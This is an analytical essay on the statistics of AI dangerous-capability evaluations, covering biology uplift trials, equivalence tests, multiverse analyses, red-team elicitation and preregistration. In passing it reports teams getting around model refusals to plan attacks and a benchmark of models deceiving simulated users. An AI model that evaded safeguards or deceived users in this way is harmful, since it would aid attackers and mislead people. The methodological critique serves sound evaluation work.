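A p-value above 0.05 means the data would not be very surprising if the model made no difference, but in a small study they may be no more surprising if the model made a large difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on a series of laboratory tasks. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759.

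Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. At the bottom of the range, the models would cut people's chance of success by about three quarters. At the top, they would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, and most people would consider that help if the task were making a dangerous virus.

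Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would then give 90% power. But the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if the models doubled the odds of success, and about a 73% chance if they tripled them.

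To support a claim that a model gives no meaningful help, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin stated in advance. The usual method tests the result against each end of the margin at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. For a claim about danger, only the upper end matters, because the concern is whether the model makes attackers more successful.

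By a rough calculation, the 90% interval for the laboratory trial extends up to about 2.2. Hong and colleagues could therefore have concluded that any increase was smaller than a margin of 3, but not that it was smaller than a margin of 2. Someone who saw the data before choosing a margin could pick the one that gave the answer they wanted.

An equivalence test is easier to pass when the treatment is weak, as with non-inferiority trials in medicine. If participants hardly used the model, even a very narrow confidence interval around "no difference" would be little evidence of how much it could help someone who used it more. A study could guard against this by adding a third group tutored by a human expert. If even the tutor made no measurable difference, the study could not have detected help from a model either.

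### Two studies of attack planning in 2024

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. They split 12 three-person teams across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a model. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

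Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, with half the experts judging biology and half judging operations. RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so a plan that was strong in one respect and very weak in the other scored poorly. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what these models could assist with, but said they had not measured how far beyond.

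The published scores give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the model's effect, and the study had only about an even chance of detecting a true gain of one point. The low scores are more reassuring than the p-value, because the experts didn't rate any plan, with or without a model, as good enough to carry out. However, Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their teams may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers.

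Refusals also complicate the result. One of the models declined many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web, so for those teams the study partly measured the model's safeguards. Mouton and colleagues then added a team skilled at getting around such safeguards, which produced the best plan, scoring 5.24. They attribute its biological score mainly to careful reading of scientific papers and not to the model. Only four experts scored this plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last, despite having a model. Differences between teams seemed to matter more than access to a model, and with so few teams, those differences could easily have hidden a moderate effect of access.

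OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI measured how accurate, complete and original the answers were, how long they took, and how hard people found the tasks.

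With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students 0.25 higher. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of the differences was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. The experts' larger gain doesn't show that GPT-4 helps experts more, because they had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while students spent some of their time trying to get around refusals.

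OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". "At most" implies an upper limit, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't establish one. OpenAI says that with 100 participants, the study could detect only very large effects. The scoring may also have hidden some of the help. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that a person who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even if those were correct.

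Neither study provides much evidence about today's models. In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. OpenAI has since classed its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, according to *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Models had improved in the meantime, so these later judgements don't prove that the 2024 conclusions were wrong about the models tested.

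### Did a correction hide an effect?

OpenAI made 50 comparisons between the groups, using five measures on each of five tasks, separately for experts and students. If GPT-4 made no difference to any of them, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by requiring a p-value below 0.001 for each of the 50 tests.

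The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose a model raises scores by 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test would detect this about 87% of the time at the 5% level, but only about a third of the time at the 0.1% level.

In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that if it had assessed only total accuracy, without correcting for other tests, the difference would have been significant. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have run this test. The study was meant to test whether a language model makes people more accurate, so in his view it had one obvious hypothesis and needed no correction. He considers the mistake the opposite of p-hacking, and probably unintentional.

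Marcus is right that OpenAI's correction was suited to finding out which of the 50 differences were real. Deciding whether GPT-4 helps at all requires one test that combines the tasks. But total accuracy was one of several reasonable choices, and the case for it would be stronger if OpenAI had named it as the primary outcome before collecting the data. Choosing it after seeing the scores is the kind of decision that Gelman and Loken warn about.

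Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to reach a worrying score on one task, formulation, but this was 4 people out of 25 against 1 out of 25. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17% of the time. He also notes that experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks. If the tasks were independent coin flips, that would happen only one time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so a GPT-4 group that happened to include more capable experts would probably have done better on every task.

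Marcus recommends a new study with more experts and a single test fixed in advance. That would settle whether there is an effect, but not whether the effect is dangerous. OpenAI said it didn't know what size of increase would be meaningful, so even a statistically significant gain of 0.88 points would not have answered that question.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

Both 2024 studies scored written answers. Hong and colleagues tested whether models could help beginners do the laboratory work. From June to August 2025, their 153 participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Nobody taught them laboratory techniques or gave them written procedures. The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells,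 assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some biological questions. Hong and colleagues gave both groups four hours of training in using language models. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

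The results on the separate tasks look more favourable to the models than the primary outcome does. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing four tasks separately, because they regarded each as a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125, so the second difference is significant only without the correction, and reasonable analysts disagree about whether to apply one. When the team split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

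Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that interval. They estimated an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all.

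These results make it more likely than not that the models give some help, especially with growing cells, so they don't support a claim of no help. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That describes what happened in the trial, but it is too strong a claim about the models' true effect, because the data are consistent with more than a doubling. The Bayesian estimate gives better grounds for doubting a very large average effect on single tasks. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because attackers might have better tools built around the models.

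The team lowered the amount of virus needed for success from 100 billion to 20 billion copies per millilitre, because participants had too little material to reach the original target. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to rare successes. The analysts made both changes before they knew which group each participant was in, so they couldn't have chosen the rules to get the result they preferred.

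#### Were the models or the beginners at fault?

A common explanation for the result is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found that the models' mistakes also contributed. They studied a step that needs no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list of 17.

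Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 assembled the DNA. This raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% to as much as 41%, so lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than the original count suggested.

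Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. The newest models in the original trial date from August 2025 and became available only in its last weeks. By December 2026 they were more than a year old, so the trial provides little evidence about what current models could do for beginners.

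The outcome measure also matters. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied models from about the same time in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave beginners biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the beginners with models also beat experts working without AI.

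| Study | People | Models | Main outcome | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Summer 2023 | Quality of an attack plan, 1 to 9 | 0.22 points lower, not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | 0.88 points higher for experts, 0.25 for students, not significant after correction |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Mid-2025 | Completing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%, not significant |
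| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Mid-2025 | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate |

In the fourth study, only ten people answered the multiple-choice and written questions, and they alternated between working with and without a model in a fixed order instead of a random one. A few found some of the questions online. Still, a model could plausibly help a great deal with problems on a computer and much less with laboratory work. A developer who wants to reassure people could cite the laboratory trial, while a critic could cite the computer study. The laboratory trial is closer to the danger, but a skilled technician who lacks only knowledge might benefit more from a model than the trial's beginners did.

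Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often outscored the beginners who were using them, so the participants were evidently not getting the best from the models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing people alone, the model alone and the two together, partly so that researchers can see whether the person or the model contributed more to the result. If the model does better by itself, a small uplift may grow once users learn to trust its answers.

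### How strong should the evidence be?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes planning uplift studies around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Researchers would recruit enough people for 95% power to detect an effect of that size. If they found no significant difference, they would run an equivalence test with margins set in advance, and report p-values both before and after any correction.

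The paper gives a fivefold increase in performance as its example of a worrying effect. The next table shows roughly how many people such a study would need if 6.6% of the control group succeeded, as in the laboratory trial. It assumes a one-sided test at the 5% significance level.

| Smallest increase of concern | Success rate with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 33% | 44 |
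| 3 times | 20% | 137 |
| 2 times | 13% | 439 |
| 1.5 times | 10% | 1,504 |

Hong and colleagues had enough people for the first row but not the second. A developer could therefore meet the proposed standard with a fairly small study by deciding that only a fivefold increase matters. For a weapon that could kill millions, doubling the number of people able to make it would surely matter too. But recruiting almost 900 beginners for eight weeks of laboratory work would be very expensive, and by the time they finished, the model would probably be out of date.

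The case for lenient corrections is that missing a real danger can do more harm than raising a false alarm. Wrongly concluding that a model helps attackers may lead its developer to add unnecessary safeguards or delay a useful product, while wrongly concluding that it doesn't may lead to deaths. OpenAI made a similar point in 2024, noting that most statistical methods guard against false positives, although missing a real risk could be much worse.

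*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. It lists researchers' freedom to make choices they did not specify in advance as one of the threats to a trial's statistical conclusions. The simulations by Simmons and colleagues showed how a few such choices can produce an apparent effect from random numbers. If a field kept announcing effects that later vanished, people would also be less likely to take its real warnings seriously.

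The strict threshold would make an underpowered trial even less likely to detect a real effect. If AI tripled the odds of success in the laboratory trial, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 would reduce the power from 73% to under 40%. This does little harm if researchers use the threshold only to decide when they can announce that a model helps, but it is dangerous if they treat every result that doesn't meet it as evidence of safety.

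Both proposals can work if each claim has to meet its own standard. A researcher who says that a model helps attackers should show that the effect is unlikely to be chance, and one who says that it gives no meaningful help should show that the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Many studies will show neither, so their result is inconclusive. A developer who has to decide on safeguards in the meantime can still use the estimate and its interval. For the laboratory trial, the developer would plan for the possibility that the models more than doubled a beginner's chance of success.

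## How would a multiverse analysis of an absence claim work?

The confidence interval in the laboratory trial shows how far chance could have moved the result, but not how the result might have differed if Hong and colleagues had chosen different tasks, trained people for longer or counted success differently. Researchers can measure this second kind of uncertainty with a multiverse analysis, in which they run and report all the reasonable specifications instead of one.

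Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed a study that had reported that fertility makes single women less religious and women in relationships more so. The original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, who counted as single and whom to exclude, and each decision had several reasonable answers. For one of the study's two samples, these answers combined into 120 versions of the data. Only 7 of them, including the published version, gave a statistically significant effect.

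Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed the specification curve, which plots the results of many specifications from lowest to highest and marks below each one the choices that produced it. Readers can then see whether, for example, all the high results share one exclusion rule. Their definition, quoted in *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026), also requires the specifications to be justified, valid and non-redundant. The last step is a joint statistical test of whether the results as a whole are more extreme than they would be if there were no effect in any specification. The joint test is little help with an absence claim, because weak capability tests would also produce results that look like no effect.

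### Building the set

Psychologists usually apply these methods to data they already have. But in capability testing, most choices change how the model behaves, so most specifications need new runs. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of network attack, and the developer's testers list four choices.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Describe the task, state the goal explicitly, or ask for a plan first | 3 |
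| Scaffold | Two that stop when the model's memory is full, and two that summarise the history and continue | 4 |
| Budget | 10 million or 50 million tokens | 2 |
| Training | None, or fine-tuning on worked examples | 2 |

The testers need a reason for including each option. *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), suggests reviewing the options used in published studies, consulting experts, or asking independent teams for their preferred method. For a claim about misuse, the best reason to include an option is that the attacker could use it.

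Short and colleagues also ask whether the options are equivalent, meaning that they answer the same question. It is defensible to give a model a working proof of concept in a hacking test, but testers who want to know whether the model can write an exploit from scratch should analyse those runs separately.

Some options make sense individually but not together. For example, Karmakar and Chatterjee's models scored below chance when a test asked them to reason before answering and had a grader check whether the answer began with the right letter. Other combinations are redundant. In the invented example, the two simpler scaffolds always stop before 10 million tokens, so a larger budget wouldn't affect them. The testers therefore drop 12 of the 48 combinations, leaving 36.

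With 20 tasks per specification, they need 720 runs. AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with a 50-million-token limit. At that price, the runs would cost at most about $7,200, plus the fine-tuning. Adding a second grader would cost very little, because it could regrade the saved transcripts.

If the full set of specifications is too large to run, researchers can run a random sample. A random sample can show how much the results vary, but it is a poor way to find a rare success. If 10 out of 1,000 specifications work, a random sample of 36 will miss all ten about 69% of the time. Testers who want to know what an attacker could achieve should use their runs on the specifications they expect to be strongest.

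After the runs, the testers plot the scores in order and look for options that recur among the highest. Suppose the model succeeds only when it has both a scaffold that summarises the history and 50 million tokens. If the testers started with a simple scaffold and the small budget and changed one thing at a time, every score would be zero, because neither change helps without the other. But 12 of the 36 specifications have both, so the testers would find the ability and see what it depends on.

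### A multiverse of safety scores

There appears to be no published multiverse analysis of a test that found a dangerous capability absent. The nearest large example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), examines safety behaviour. Gringras tested six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on four benchmarks. These measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations.

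On average, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. Two of the scaffolds each lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating a difference as negligible. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has separate calls to the model answer them, and combines the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points.

To see whether this finding depended on the analysis, Gringras varied three choices: which benchmarks to include (three options), which models to include (three), and how to handle answers the grader couldn't read (two). The fall under map-reduce was statistically significant in all 18 resulting specifications. In a broader, exploratory specification curve, Gringras varied nine choices across 384 specifications. The fall was significant in 91% of the 256 that included map-reduce.

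In the main analysis, a scaffold that calls the model a second time to criticise its first answer made the models very slightly less safe, but in 74% of the specifications in the broader curve, it made them significantly safer. A researcher who ran a single analysis could have reported either result in good faith.

Gringras had listed 29 analytic choices in advance and planned roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, so even the larger curve covers only part of the plan. Both curves come from reanalysing answers that Gringras had already collected, so they show how the choice of analysis affects a conclusion about scaffolds. They don't show what would have happened with better prompts or larger budgets, which matter more for an absence claim.

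A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same 220 questions. Safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 points between the two formats. On the sycophancy questions, the share of good answers was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 did best in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 in open-ended form. On general-knowledge questions, the score was 9.2 points lower in open-ended form. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and grader.

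The format may also explain part of the drop under map-reduce, because the calls that answered the separate parts rarely received the multiple-choice options. When Gringras restored the options on a subset of questions, four of the five models retested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

The averages also don't show how much the models differed. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average across models rose by 0.4. A developer who relied on that average would wrongly conclude that the scaffold made no difference to either of these models.

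Gringras also checked five exploratory findings with two graders, a keyword search and a language model. The keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the five findings. It flagged 39.3% of one set of intermediate answers as leaking information, while the language model flagged 4.4%. An earlier version of the paper used the keyword search, contrary to the registered plan.

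The specification curve did not reveal one fault. In a side test of commercial agent software, a grading program sometimes read the pronoun "I" as a multiple-choice answer, which created most of a 48-point gap between two products. Gringras found the fault by reading the raw answers. A multiverse analysis varies only the choices on its list, so it can't expose a mistake that nobody thought of as a choice.

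Gringras did not test dangerous capabilities, and names that as the most important next step.

### When the judge changes the ranking

A smaller multiverse also concerns behaviour. In *ASSERT*, a Microsoft project, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-5.5 avoided deceiving a simulated user in 120 conversations. The rate was 82% with their starting specification. They then repeated the conversations three times with the same settings, and the rate varied between 82% and 87%, which gave them an idea of how much chance alone could change the result.

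Several choices changed the rate by more than that. Replacing the model that played the user raised it above 90%. Three models also judged conversations with each of three systems.

| Model tested | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 | Judged by Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 is 18 points ahead of Opus 4.7 according to one judge and 17 points behind according to another. Even where two judges gave similar rates, they often flagged different conversations. The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges gave rates for GPT-5.5 that were only two points apart, but of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged ten.

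Fogliato and colleagues suggest that a gap between two systems probably shouldn't decide a release if it is smaller than the shift that reasonable alternative choices produce. The same caution applies to a score just below a capability threshold. If changing the grader moves the score by 15 points, a score three points below the threshold offers little reassurance.

### Which result to report

A multiverse analysis produces many results, and different summaries of them can support opposite conclusions. Suppose that in the invented network-attack test, the 12 specifications with a summarising scaffold and the large budget score between 15% and 40%, averaging 25%, and the other 24 score zero.

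| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Median score | 0% |
| Average score | 8% |
| Share of specifications with no success | 67% |
| Best score | 40% |

With a threshold of 20%, a developer could truthfully report that the average score was well below it and that most specifications found nothing. But an attacker wouldn't choose a specification at random. For a claim about what an attacker could achieve, the relevant result comes from the best credible specification, which is the highest-scoring one the attacker could plausibly put together, with successes the testers have checked. An expert team's unpublished scaffold belongs in the analysis for a government attacker but probably not for a beginner.

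Extreme bounds analysis, a method from 1983, is a precedent for searching for the highest result. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper about visualising multiverse analyses, describes it as a search for the smallest and largest estimates that any specification produces, but testing an absence claim requires only the largest.

The spread of results is more useful for claims about typical behaviour, such as how often a model misleads ordinary users. But the median result isn't necessarily what a typical user would see. If most users have the same scaffold, results from that scaffold should get more weight, however many other scaffolds the testers included. Short and colleagues warn that a result isn't more likely to be correct just because more specifications produce it. They advise treating the result of every defensible specification as possible.

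Averages and medians are also easy to manipulate. If the developer added another 36 specifications with no tools and a tiny budget, the average would fall from 8% to 4% and the share with no success would rise from 67% to 83%, though the model would be just as dangerous. The best score would still be 40%. Adding specifications can raise the best score but never lower it, so a developer who wants a low best score has to leave out strong specifications.

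### The best score is partly luck

But luck inflates the best score, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good scaffolds. Another test might have 36 specifications with 20 tasks each, and a true success rate of 30% whatever the testers choose. If the errors are independent, the model will on average solve between 10 and 11 tasks (about 52%) under the best specification and about two (10%) under the worst. The specification curve would climb from 10% to 52% even though the testers' choices made no difference.

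If the threshold were 50%, at least one specification would reach it 83% of the time. The testers therefore need to rerun the best specification on held-out tasks. On 100 new tasks, it would probably score between 21% and 39%, and would almost never reach 50%. Starting with 200 tasks per specification instead of 20 would also help, because the best score would then be about 37%.

The inflation is often smaller in practice because specifications use the same tasks. If the model can solve only ten of the 20 tasks, each 60% of the time, its average is still 30%, but the best of 36 scores would be about 45%. Testers can measure the effect of chance directly by repeating one specification several times, as Fogliato and colleagues did.

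If all 720 runs in the network-attack test fail and the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the average success rate across the specifications is 0.4%. But an attacker would use the best specification, and the testers ran that one only 20 times, so its upper limit is 14%. If one specification worked 10% of the time and the other 35 never worked, the testers would still see 720 failures in about 12% of such tests.

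To bring the limit for every specification down to 1%, the testers would need 299 failures in each, or almost 10,800 runs in total. They could use fewer runs by measuring partial progress, such as how many steps of an attack the model completed, and making most of the extra runs with the specifications where the model got furthest. That could miss a specification where the model usually makes no progress but occasionally succeeds.

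### Who chooses the specifications?

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn against taking multiverse analysis too seriously. Gelman helped invent the method. They see it mainly as a tool for reflecting on and criticising a study, and are more doubtful about using it to persuade sceptics or settle a question.

One of their objections is that the specifications may answer different questions. They cite a multiverse analysis of political science research that found very large variation in results. *IPMAN* counts 3.6 billion specifications in it. A critic reanalysed it after choosing a precise question and found that many of the specifications were no longer justified, and that these had caused much of the variation.

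This objection is serious for a claim about the spread of results, since testers can widen or narrow the spread by mixing questions. It is less serious for a claim about what an attacker could do, provided the testers first define the attacker. Using a public scaffold and fine-tuning an open-weight model are different methods, but the results of both help show whether a beginner could carry out the attack.

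The objection that the analyst still picks the set of analyses is harder to answer. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams who studied teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology. One team ran a specification curve analysis and concluded that any association was small. The other disagreed with some of the choices, ran its own specification curve analysis on the same data, and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media. Neither team had to hide anything to get its result. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, writing that "a multiverse is only as informative as the alternatives it includes".

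For an absence claim, the worst outcome is a large set of weak specifications that all fail. Suppose Meta's researchers had tested GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow challenges with 20 wordings of their prompt and three levels of randomness, but no tools. They would probably have reported 60 specifications with scores near zero, and their conclusion would have looked very robust. Project Naptime's tools would still have raised the score to 1.00. Rohrer and colleagues worry that a large number of analyses can create false certainty, and that readers can hardly criticise hundreds of them one by one. Here, the 60 specifications would amount to little more than one test, because the model would have no tools in any of them.

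Testers can guard against this by first trying each specification on a model known to have the ability and leaving out any that never succeeds there. Short and colleagues describe a similar check for data analysis, in which each method must meet a minimum quality standard before it enters the set. They also warn against choosing methods by effect size, because a biased method may produce the largest effect. In capability testing, a high score is a good reason to look more closely at a specification, but testers still have to rule out cheating, grading mistakes and luck.

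These objections matter less to a critic than to a developer, because a critic can refute an absence claim with one specification that works reliably and that an attacker could use. The developer has to persuade people that no such specification is missing from the set, and adding more specifications of the same kind won't do that.

### Independent red teams

A researcher who runs a multiverse analysis can still selectively add or omit options. Letting people with no stake in the result choose the specifications would partly address this problem, and *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes doing so in psychology. In capability testing, a developer could ask several red teams to work separately, each with its own prompts, scaffolds and training methods, and then combine their specifications into one set. Many-analysts studies suggest that independent teams would make quite different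 choices.

If each of five teams had an independent 40% chance of finding a specification that elicits the ability, all five would miss it only 8% of the time. Real teams are less independent because they read the same papers, use similar tools, and may all get the same limited access from the developer. If the ability appears only after fine-tuning and none of the teams can fine-tune the model, none will find it, however many teams there are. The developer should therefore vary the teams' access and backgrounds as well as their number, and publish every team's results.

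AI agents could make large sets of specifications much easier to build. Bertran and colleagues argue that running many AI analysts makes it practical to map the results of different choices without listing every specification by hand. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applied the idea to 324 finance papers, using agents built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. One agent fixed the set of specifications before any agent could see an alternative result, and no agent checked its own work, two rules that a capability tester could copy.

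But agents built on one model may all overlook the same attack, and an agent shouldn't choose the tests for the model it runs on. Gringras built most of the evaluation software with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Leaving that model out reduced the fall under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 biased the software. Gringras recommends that an independent team repeat the study with software built using a different model.

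Even a good team can't list every useful option at the start. Kang and colleagues improved their scaffold only after reading the summaries in which models had wrongly given up. Red teams need time to read failed runs and invent new specifications. They should record which specifications they added after seeing results, and also test those on new tasks.

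## Can the elicitation procedure be fixed in advance?

A red team that keeps inventing specifications also has to decide when to stop. If it stops once the scores look reassuringly low, readers can't tell that the timing depended on the results. With preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses, methods and decision rules before they collect the data, usually in a repository that dates the entry, so readers can later compare the plan with what the researchers did.

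Drug researchers were registering trials long before psychologists, who took up the practice after learning how often their findings failed to replicate. In a large replication project in 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications found one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, which suggests that registering a plan stops researchers from picking whichever analysis worked.

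A plan for capability testing also has to make sure the testers do enough, because more null results would not be a sign of success.

For an absence claim, the plan needs to name the exact version of the model, because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. It should give the prompts word for word, the tools, the budget for each attempt, and the grader with its own prompt and version. It should also state which runs the testers will exclude, how they will count refusals, and when they will stop both the search for better elicitation and the final runs. The plan should also contain the decision threshold, the score below which the testers will say that the model lacks the capability. If a developer has set the threshold at 20% in the plan, it can't raise it to 25% after seeing a score of 23%.

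### Thirty-one choices

Vaccaro examines experiments that use AI agents as participants, as psychology studies use people. The paper lists 31 choices that researchers could adjust until they get the result they expected. Most of these choices also arise in capability tests, where adjusting them can hide a model's ability. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Group in Vaccaro's list | Some of the choices | How a choice could lower a capability score |
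|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent | Model version, randomness, token budget | Test only a version that refuses |
| Scaffold and environment | Memory, tools, number of agents | Clear the model's memory between steps |
| Prompts | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions | Leave out the worked examples |
| Design | Tasks, number of attempts | Keep only the hardest tasks |
| Processing the answers | Reading answers, refusals, retries | Never retry after a dropped connection |
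| Analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, exclusions | Report the average instead of the best set-up |
| Reporting | Pilot studies, selective reporting | Omit a pilot in which the model succeeded |

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro simulated a test of anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Nine models answered five questions, with three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, and three ways of presenting the number. Vaccaro analysed the answers both with and without outliers, which makes 2,430 specifications. On Vaccaro's index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.0.

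A researcher could have chosen results from this set to argue that models are anchored like people, that they aren't anchored at all, or that they react in the opposite way. The researcher could even have made a selected result look robust by reporting "consistent" anchoring in three models from different companies. A developer could similarly report that it found no sign of a dangerous capability using three different scaffolds, without mentioning that it found one using a fourth.

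The simulation probably overstates the problem for a claim about one model. Some of the spread comes from comparing nine models, which may really differ in how easily a number sways them. Each model accounts for only 270 of the specifications, and the results within one model may agree more closely. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models are prone to anchoring.

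### A record of the pilot tests

Under Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers would report the settings listed above and their history of pilot testing, including how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one isn't misconduct, but readers need to know about the other fourteen. In a capability test, they would also want to know whether the registered prompt was the best or worst of the fifteen.

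The template also lets researchers change their plan in stages if they write the rules for the changes beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, the researchers give the model 500 more tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they switch to harder questions. Researchers can also register a whole multiverse and how they will summarise it. For an absence claim, they could commit to reporting the highest score.

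Horton and colleagues, who study language models as simulated economic agents, doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of set-ups and leave no trace of them. For capability testing, Vaccaro has the better argument. A sceptic can rerun a cheap experiment, but often can't get the same version of the model and may not have time to try many set-ups. Publishing the code for the final test doesn't solve this either, because it omits the set-ups the team abandoned.

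A dishonest team could still run all its tests first and then register a plan that fits the results. Vaccaro's template has researchers attest that they haven't begun collecting data, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent it.

#### Showing that the plan came first

Developers may not want to publish the plan for a weapons test, since it could help attackers or end up in a model's training data. They can instead publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from the plan's file that changes if the file is altered even slightly. Once they release the plan, or show it privately to a regulator, anyone with the file can recompute the hash and check that the plan hasn't changed.

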